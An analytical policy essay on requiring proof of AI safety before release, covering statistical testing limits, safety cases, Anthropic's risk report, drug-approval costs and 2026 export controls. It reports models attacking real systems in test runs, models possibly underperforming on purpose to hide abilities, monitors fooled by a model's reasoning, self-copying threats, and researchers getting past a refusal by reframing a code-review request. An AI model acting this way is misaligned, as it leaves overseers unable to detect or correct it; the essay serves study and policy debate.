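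The reader thought the rule would make sense if researchers already knew some kinds of model were safe and wanted developers to stick to those. Without that knowledge, a regulator applying the rule literally would have to refuse every model. A more lenient regulator might accept thousands of pages of paperwork that prove very little. It might also ask for proof of something narrow, such as that a chatbot never uses racial slurs, which has little to do with catastrophe.

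In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today", but that more dangerous models might need such evidence.

### The limits of testing

The most obvious way to show that a model is safe is to test it many times. Suppose it fails dangerously in a fraction *p* of tasks. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A developer that sees no failures in 3/*p* tasks can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 with this confidence takes about 300,000 tasks if the model never fails, and about 474,000 if it fails once.

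An AI developer can run 300,000 tests. The runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems took between 10 and 34 hours each. If each test took a day, one copy of a model would need more than 800 years to finish them all, but 10,000 copies could finish in a month.

However, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 tasks is far too high if a single failure could be a catastrophe, because people may give a popular model billions of tasks. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the whole period of use. If the model will do *N* tasks in that period, its failure rate has to be below 0.001/*N*, and showing that takes 3,000 × *N* tests. To get approval for one year of use, the developer would have to run as many tests as the model would do tasks in 3,000 years at the same rate of use.

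Engineers ran into the same problem with aircraft. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight-control software that must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. To show this by testing, one computer would have to run for about 340,000 years without failing, by the 3/*p* rule. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish such high reliability. The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only about even.

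Airlines use such software anyway. The Airbus A320, which pilots fly through computers, entered service in 1988. Regulators relied on evidence about how engineers had designed, reviewed and tested its software, rather than waiting for a billion hours of tests. So a company can make an acceptable case for a critical system without proving its reliability statistically. But an AI developer can't offer the same kind of design evidence, because no engineer chooses a model's weights.

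### Tests that resemble real use

The 3/*p* rule also assumes that the tests fairly represent what the model will do in use. Anthropic says that building such tests for alignment is an open research problem.

Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July contained attacks on real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. A developer that tried 3,000 similar runs would have had an 88% chance of seeing no attack. All six runs were in exercises built by the same outside partner, so a developer that left out those exercises might have seen no attacks in a million runs.

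A catastrophe that can happen only once is even harder to test for. A developer can't let its model cause real catastrophes, so it has to use stand-ins, such as giving the model a fake opportunity to copy itself to an outside server. A capable model may recognise that the opportunity is fake. There may also be no past cases from which to calculate a failure rate, as when a company first lets a model run its research.

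The developer can make the problem more manageable by splitting the disaster into steps and testing each one separately. Suppose a disaster can happen only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a million. Checking each safeguard takes about 300 trials, or 900 in total, compared with 3 million for the whole system.

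But if one trick defeats all three safeguards, they fail together 1 time in 100. Butler and Finelli raised this problem about backup programs. To show that the programs would fail independently, engineers would need roughly as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

### Arguments short of proof

Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument that a developer could use in a safety case.

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it can't cause a catastrophe. Testers list plans that the model or its users might follow to cause one, and design stand-in tasks that anyone carrying out those plans would need to be able to do. The developer then trains the model specifically on those tasks. If it still can't do them, it probably can't carry out the plans either, though the testers may have missed a plan.

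This argument works well for weak systems. Anthropic's 2023 policy required no safeguards for a chess program or a language model from 2018, because such systems obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe. The critic's claim that a requirement to prove safety would ban all AI development is therefore too strong.

The argument from inability is becoming harder to support for frontier models. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had not used basic techniques to bring out a model's full abilities. In February 2026 it said that ruling out its threshold for automating AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. By August it was less confident, partly because its test tasks no longer detected improvements in its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

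A developer can argue instead that its safeguards will stop a dangerous model from doing harm. Testers check this by trying to get past the safeguards, assuming that the model or its user will try as hard as possible to cause a catastrophe.

The safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos Preview was available for about two weeks through a route that didn't run the filters for dangerous biology questions. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out. A safety case that relied on those filters would have been wrong for those two weeks, however well the filters had done in tests.

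If a model could cause a catastrophe and get past the safeguards, the developer has to argue that the model is trustworthy by showing that it behaves well in a wide range of situations and will keep doing so. Clymer and colleagues warn that a model may misbehave in response to rare inputs that no tester tried, or because real use differs from the tests. The developer would also have to rule out that the model is behaving well only until it gets a better opportunity to misbehave, which Clymer and colleagues expect will probably take fundamental advances in research.

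To show that still more powerful systems are safe, the developer might rely on the judgment of other AI systems. But it would first have to show that those other systems were trustworthy, which is the same problem.

Clymer and colleagues rated 16 specific arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful AI. None got full marks on all three.

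Better evidence could strengthen these arguments. Wasil and colleagues suggest a behavioural test in which a novice helps to train an AI system on a task, and an expert then checks whether the system learned to do the task or only to give answers the novice would believe. A developer could also try to show that it understands a model's internal workings by predicting what the model will do in new situations.

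Evidence about training might be the most useful. A tester who examines a finished model may have to catch it trying to deceive them, whereas a developer might find a training method that never produces a deceptive model. But Wasil and colleagues found few mathematical guarantees about frontier models. The most common research of this kind tries to prove that a model's output won't change if somebody alters the input slightly, which is much weaker than proving that a chatbot will never help someone make a weapon.

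### Anthropic's case for Mythos 5

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what such an argument looks like in practice. Its longest-developed part concerns the risk that a misaligned model uses its access inside an organisation to raise the chance of a later catastrophe. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, called Model 2, that Anthropic uses only internally. In plain terms, Anthropic makes eight claims:

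1. The models are unlikely to be good at hiding bad behaviour from Anthropic's oversight.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects the models' behaviour widely, but that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations is low.
5. Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by known misalignment, or by misalignment that appears only in particular situations.
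6. Anthropic is somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe caused by unknown, widespread misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways that things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

For each kind of misalignment, the risk is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would be expected to cause, times the share of that harm that Anthropic would fail to prevent. Anthropic states its claims in words such as "unlikely", so a regulator would have to put numbers on them before comparing the result with a threshold. These invented numbers show how much depends on whether the model can hide what it is doing:

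| | If the model can't hide | If the model can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it has a dangerous form of misalignment | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that it would then try something catastrophic | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that the safeguards would fail | 20% | 80% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 0.04% | 4% |

If the regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that the model can hide, the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.04% + 0.05 × 4%, or about 0.24%. Most of that risk comes from the case where the model can hide. To get the risk below 0.1%, the regulator would have to be about 98.5% sure that it can't.

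Anthropic's argument is weakest here. Its evidence is mostly that the models do badly on tests of the relevant skills, such as reasoning without writing the reasoning down or disguising an action. But a model that was good at hiding its abilities might do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz raises this problem in *Anthropic Risk Report*, though he thinks the models probably lack these skills for now and finds some reassurance in evidence from the models' internals. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the models could hide their abilities, and puts this possibility first in its list of limitations.

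Mowshowitz also objects to the claim that Anthropic has considered enough dangers. Anthropic examined eight, including sabotage of safety research, tampering with the training data of later models and a model copying itself outside the company, but there could be others that nobody thought of. He adds that the argument for ruling out misalignment that appears only in particular situations rests mostly on past experience, which is a poor guide if the dangerous situation has never come up.

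The claim that Anthropic would catch a misaligned model in time has also lost some support. Anthropic reasons that such a model would have to try more than once, and that the company's monitoring would probably detect at least one attempt. Yet Anthropic took months to notice that its models had attacked real systems. It later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after it has acted, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Its live monitors, however, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

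The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk to "low" even though it thought its arguments "likely still support" the earlier rating of "very low". Anthropic was sensible to allow for mistakes in its own reasoning, but none of the eight claims determines how large that allowance should be. A regulator would also have to judge how much to allow.

In an outside review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was also more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

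In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument on METR's behalf. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not investigate the evidence. Clymer and colleagues suggest a stronger check, in which regulators review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, as if the system were on trial, so that someone is responsible for finding dangers the safety case missed.

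### Evidence to a standard

Advocates reply that they use "proof" to mean evidence that meets a standard. Under the 2023 proposal, developers would provide evidence for a government body to review. Another reader suggested calling the requirement a "burden of evidence" to avoid confusion.

This answers the literal objection, but whether a developer can pass still depends on the standard. In the earlier example of irreversible harm, the regulator had to be about 94% or 99% sure that a release was safe, depending on the size of the loss. A developer might meet either standard with a good safety case and sound outside reviews. The example threshold for a biological or loss-of-control disaster was 1 in 100,000, and the chance that a safety case contains a serious mistake is probably far larger than the risk it is supposed to measure.

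A regulator can also raise the standard as models become more capable. A weak model might need only a few tests to show that it can't do serious harm, while a model that could design a pathogen would need tested safeguards and outside review. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting a lower acceptable probability for more severe outcomes, as aviation authorities do. They also recommend that auditors keep checking a safety case after approving it, and revoke approval if new evidence shows that the case no longer holds. The developer then doesn't have to foresee everything at the start, though revoking approval is little use after a catastrophe.

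The advocates' boldest reply is that the regulator should refuse a dangerous system if nobody can show it to be safe. On this view, the difficulty of proof comes from the system itself, and the requirement works as intended when it blocks that system. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies the idea to a possible US government project to build AI that matches people at all mental work. The project would need an affirmative safety case at formal checkpoints before moving to the next stage. Its leaders could also give up the goal of building such AI quickly if compelling evidence showed that they couldn't do it safely.

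Advocates who give this reply concede that the requirement would ban some systems, at least for a time. The reply is persuasive if there is good reason to think a system could do catastrophic harm, but not if the system is merely hard to understand, because a developer may be unable to prove that even a harmless system is safe. Advocates should also tell developers what evidence would end the ban. Otherwise "not until proven safe" could mean never, and a legislature should debate the requirement as a permanent ban.

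### Today's models and stronger ones

Most AI systems could meet this requirement. The maker of a translation program or a small chatbot can show that its product is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and a regulator could exempt such products without asking for evidence.

Developers of today's frontier models can make a serious case that their systems are safe, but only to a modest standard. They can no longer argue that their models are unable to do harm, so the case depends on safeguards and on signs that the models are not trying to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's August report suggests that a company can make this case in enough detail for outsiders to find the weak steps. The critic expected much less in 2023, when Anthropic itself thought such evidence was generally impossible to produce. Such a case may be enough for a regulator that wants to be 94% sure, but nobody can currently show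 that a frontier model meets a risk threshold of 1 in 100,000.

The safety case is also getting harder to make. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave Mythos Preview the same rating in April, but put its risk higher than that of earlier models and said work on safeguards would have to speed up to keep the risk low. By August the rating had risen to "low". Three reports from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and part of the increase came from Anthropic's doubts about its own methods, but a safety case has to overcome such doubts.

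No developer could now meet a demanding standard for much more capable models. Such a model could do more harm, might recognise more often that it is being tested, and might find ways past safeguards that its developers had not imagined. Its developer would have to show that the model was trustworthy, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Until researchers learn how, requiring proof of safety would in practice ban these models, and a legislature that adopts the requirement should be willing to defend it as a ban.

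## What would the requirement cost, and could it backfire?

Even if a developer can prove its model safe, gathering and reviewing the evidence takes time, and people have to use older models in the meantime. The best measurements of the harm from such delays come from American drug approval, which many advocates want AI regulators to copy.

### What drug approval cost

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress also required proof that new drugs worked,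 and extended the agency's deadline to 180 days.

Companies introduced an average of 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 law and 16 a year in the decade after it, according to Econlib, an online economics library. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman compared what patients lost when useful drugs never reached them with what they saved by not buying useless ones. He concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

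Critics asked how many of the missing drugs would have worked. If doctors would soon have abandoned most of them, patients lost little. The number of new drugs might also have fallen even without the law, for instance because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. And the right balance between a drug's risks and benefits depends partly on people's values, which are hard to measure, according to a 1977 essay hosted by the Cato Institute.

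Peltzman's estimate is also a poor guide to the cost of proving safety, because drug companies already had to prove safety before 1962. In the late 1950s, the agency's reviews took about seven months on average, and companies introduced more than 50 new drugs a year, a record at the time. The older drug law may be the better comparison for AI, because developers would not have to prove that their models are useful. But the 1962 law also led to stricter safety reviews, which may have caused some of the later fall in new drugs.

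Casey Mulligan, another Chicago economist, estimated that a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about $1 trillion, or roughly $5.5 billion a day, even though the agency worked unusually fast. A pandemic is an extreme case, and fewer people might have accepted a vaccine that had not finished its trials.

Requiring approval gives companies a reason to run such trials. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies produce evidence and obey the law because they can't sell a drug otherwise, while a rich technology company can budget for fines.

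Suppose a new AI model is worth $100 billion a year more to its users than the model they already have. This table shows what a delay would cost, and how many percentage points the review would have to take off the chance of a disaster to be worth that cost:

| Delay | Cost to users | Reduction needed if the disaster would cost $1 trillion | Reduction needed if it would cost $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
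| 30 days | $8 billion | 0.8 points | 0.08 points |
| 3 months | $25 billion | 2.5 points | 0.25 points |
| 1 year | $100 billion | 10 points | 1 point |

Several American bills treat $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. Even a 30-day delay to a model this valuable would cost $8 billion, so the delay would make sense only if the model might kill people or do far more than $1 billion in damage.

### An approval agency for AI

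*Certified Safe* bases its scheme on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need an agency's authorisation before training a large model, which would depend on the developer's security, timetable and estimates of what the model will be able to do. During training, the agency would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the agency would approve it for stated uses and set conditions for monitoring it.

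Frontier AI suits this scheme in some ways. Few companies can afford to train such models, and they follow similar steps in doing so, so an agency would examine a small number of similar applications. It could also check a developer's security before there was a model to steal.

The list of requirements would be much harder to write. The agency would need to know everything a safe model must do and have a reliable test for each item, and *Certified Safe* counts both among the main obstacles. It also warns that developers might use unapproved models internally, that a threshold based on computing power might cover harmless models, and that the process could slow American innovation. Two of its most urgent recommendations are to improve the tests and to start defining what makes a model ready for release.

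Drug approval also depends on the product staying the same. A developer may update its model every few months, so an agency would have to decide which updates needed a new review. If the agency reviewed every update, a developer that found a dangerous fault might have to wait for permission to fix it.

### Lost defensive uses

A delay can make people less safe by keeping a model from those who would use it for protection. When the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, security engineers lost access to both models along with everyone else.

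Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read the research that worried the government. According to her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers first asked Fable 5 to review some code for security flaws, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that a model that couldn't do it would be worse at repairing software.

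Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but said it also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

A regulator could reduce this drawback by approving a model for defenders first. The government did so on 26 June, when it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, four days before it lifted the remaining controls. But a small hospital or a town's water company is unlikely to be among the first approved, and may need the help more than a large technology company does.

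### Large companies and open models

Rules that cost every company the same amount favour large companies. If the safety evidence for one model costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue spends half. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. When Dario Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

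The cost of evidence is less of a barrier at the frontier, because training is so expensive. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training a leading model at over $100 million in 2024 and projected that it would reach $1 billion by 2027. Evidence costing $20 million would add only 2% to the 2027 figure. A six-month review may hurt a start-up more than a large company, which can live on sales of its older models. A start-up with only one model would have to pay its staff with no sales.

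The requirement would be hardest on developers that publish their models' weights. Nobody can recall a published model, so these developers would have to show that theirs stays safe after strangers have modified it. Few could do that for a frontier model, and a strict rule might leave only hosted models at the frontier. Researchers would lose the chance to study the best models closely, and organisations with confidential data could no longer run them on their own computers. These losses are worth accepting to stop instructions for making a pathogen from spreading, but not to prevent harms that people can recover from.

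### Capture

The Cato Institute expects regulatory capture at any agency with the power to decide when a model is safe enough. Capture is more likely than usual in AI because the people who understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them.

After its dispute with the government, Anthropic promised to have its technical staff work alongside government evaluators and to provide computing power for their tests. This should improve the tests, but an agency that borrows staff and computers from a company may find it harder to refuse that company's next model. It might also adopt tests that suit the company's methods and that newer rivals would struggle to pass.

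Weaker rules also risk capture, for example when developers choose and pay their own auditors. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the approval agency its own scientists and computers. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), LawAI's Charlie Bullock also favours letting a federal agency license auditors, revoke their licences and set rules on conflicts of interest. But a captured approval agency could do more damage than a captured auditor, because customers may stop asking questions about a model the government has declared safe.

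### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order stated that nothing in that part authorised a mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that the controls did exactly what the order had ruled out.

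According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and officials described their evidence to the company only verbally. The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers.

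When the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Cato Institute objected that nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

Some people might suspect that the government acted on a grudge against Anthropic. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that earlier in the year the Department of Defense had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers, so it may have been worried about what such models could do. Outsiders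 can't tell why the government acted because it hasn't published its reasons.

Bullock objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process, though he takes no position on whether the controls were justified. He expects more such decisions unless Congress passes a law, and argues that they will be less effective and less democratic than decisions made under a well-designed law. The Cato Institute considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed for AI, but concedes that a process set up by Congress would at least include published reasons and a chance to appeal. It calls the informal process "somehow worse than a formal licensing process".

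Critics of approval laws therefore can't assume that the government will leave models alone if Congress does nothing. But a new law would help only if it replaced the government's improvised powers. Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but Anthropic still faced export controls three days after the release.

A requirement to prove safety could also make it easier for officials to hide a grudge against a developer. They could keep asking for more tests just by saying they weren't convinced. If they instead had to show that a model was dangerous, they would have to name a danger, which the developer could dispute.

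### Resilience instead of gatekeeping

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should worry less about which models companies release. On their site, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that safety is not a property of a model and a model nobody can misuse is as unrealistic as a computer nobody can misuse. For example, a request to fix code looks the same whether it comes from the hospital that runs the code or from a criminal looking for its weak points.

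In May 2026, after Anthropic had announced what Mythos could do, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI would change the economy slowly but thought its dangers justified restrictions on releases. It favors investing in resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms spread across the early internet, people responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws rather than restricting access to computers. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have used them to make software safer.

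Narayanan and Kapoor suggest guarding against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. They think restricting model releases would gain at most a few months, because models with published weights soon catch up. A government that wanted more time would have to restrict those models as well, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear that its powers would keep growing.

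They support some controls, including transparency and audits, and think that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They call Anthropic's early release of Mythos to defenders important but insufficient. They admit that the transition will not be smooth by default, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that governments have invested too little in resilience.

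Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute illustrates the argument with Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. Officials blamed a broken levee and built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The example supports both sides, since New Orleans needed better public services as well as a levee that held.

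Resilience can also make it easier to prove a model safe. Suppose a model would create a 1% chance of a successful biological attack each year, and DNA screening would stop nine in ten of those attacks. The chance would fall to 0.1%, and the developer might meet a threshold it would otherwise miss. But the regulator has to count only defences that already exist. Resilience also helps less against a model that escapes its developer's control, because such a model might attack the defences.

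### Testing without approval

Sam Altman proposed a cheaper alternative in June 2026. He asked Congress to give the Commerce Department more money to test AI models and more scientists who understand cyberattacks, biological weapons and national security, but not to make developers get approval before release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. After meeting him, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "light touch" framework. OpenAI had wanted stricter rules in 2023, when it openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS.

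Altman's plan would avoid most of the harm from delay, and it would give the government its own scientists, whose expertise is the best protection against regulatory capture. An approval agency would need the same scientists, so Congress could fund them now and decide later whether to require approval.

But like OpenAI's blueprint, the plan gives officials no authority to stop a release that alarms them. The export controls on Fable 5 suggest that officials may then turn to another law, which would expose developers to the arbitrary power that opponents of licensing want to avoid.

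### Limiting the cost

Advocates try to keep the cost down by exempting smaller developers. Amodei's plan, modelled on aviation, would require outside testing only for models above a threshold of computing power, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. The exemption loses little protection at first, because the most capable models generally take the most computing power to train. But developers keep finding more efficient training methods. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ in just over two years, and it would be no less dangerous. A regulator therefore needs the authority to lower the threshold or to require testing of a smaller model that shows dangerous abilities.

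Exempting companies with low revenue is riskier, because a start-up's model can be as dangerous as a large company's from its first day.

A deadline protects developers from endless reviews, but its effect depends on what happens when it passes. If the model can then go on sale automatically, the regulator has only a power to block, and a model it is too busy to review can be sold without proof of safety. If the model has to keep waiting, the deadline means little unless the developer can ask a court to order a decision. A deadline can also leave too little time to gather evidence. The three-month biology trial in the earlier example wouldn't fit into a 30-day review. A legislature could require a written decision by the deadline and allow one extension to finish a named test.

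Appeals protect developers from officials who act on a grudge or without evidence. They can do this without weakening public protection if the model stays off the market during the appeal and the court checks whether the agency followed its published standards, without repeating the whole safety review. Courts may also limit the requirement itself. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examine how the First Amendment's protection of speech and the rules that bind federal agencies could leave a licensing law open to challenge.

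Appeals are less useful against short suspensions. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and a full court case would probably have taken longer. But the prospect of defending their reasons to a judge would have made officials write them down.
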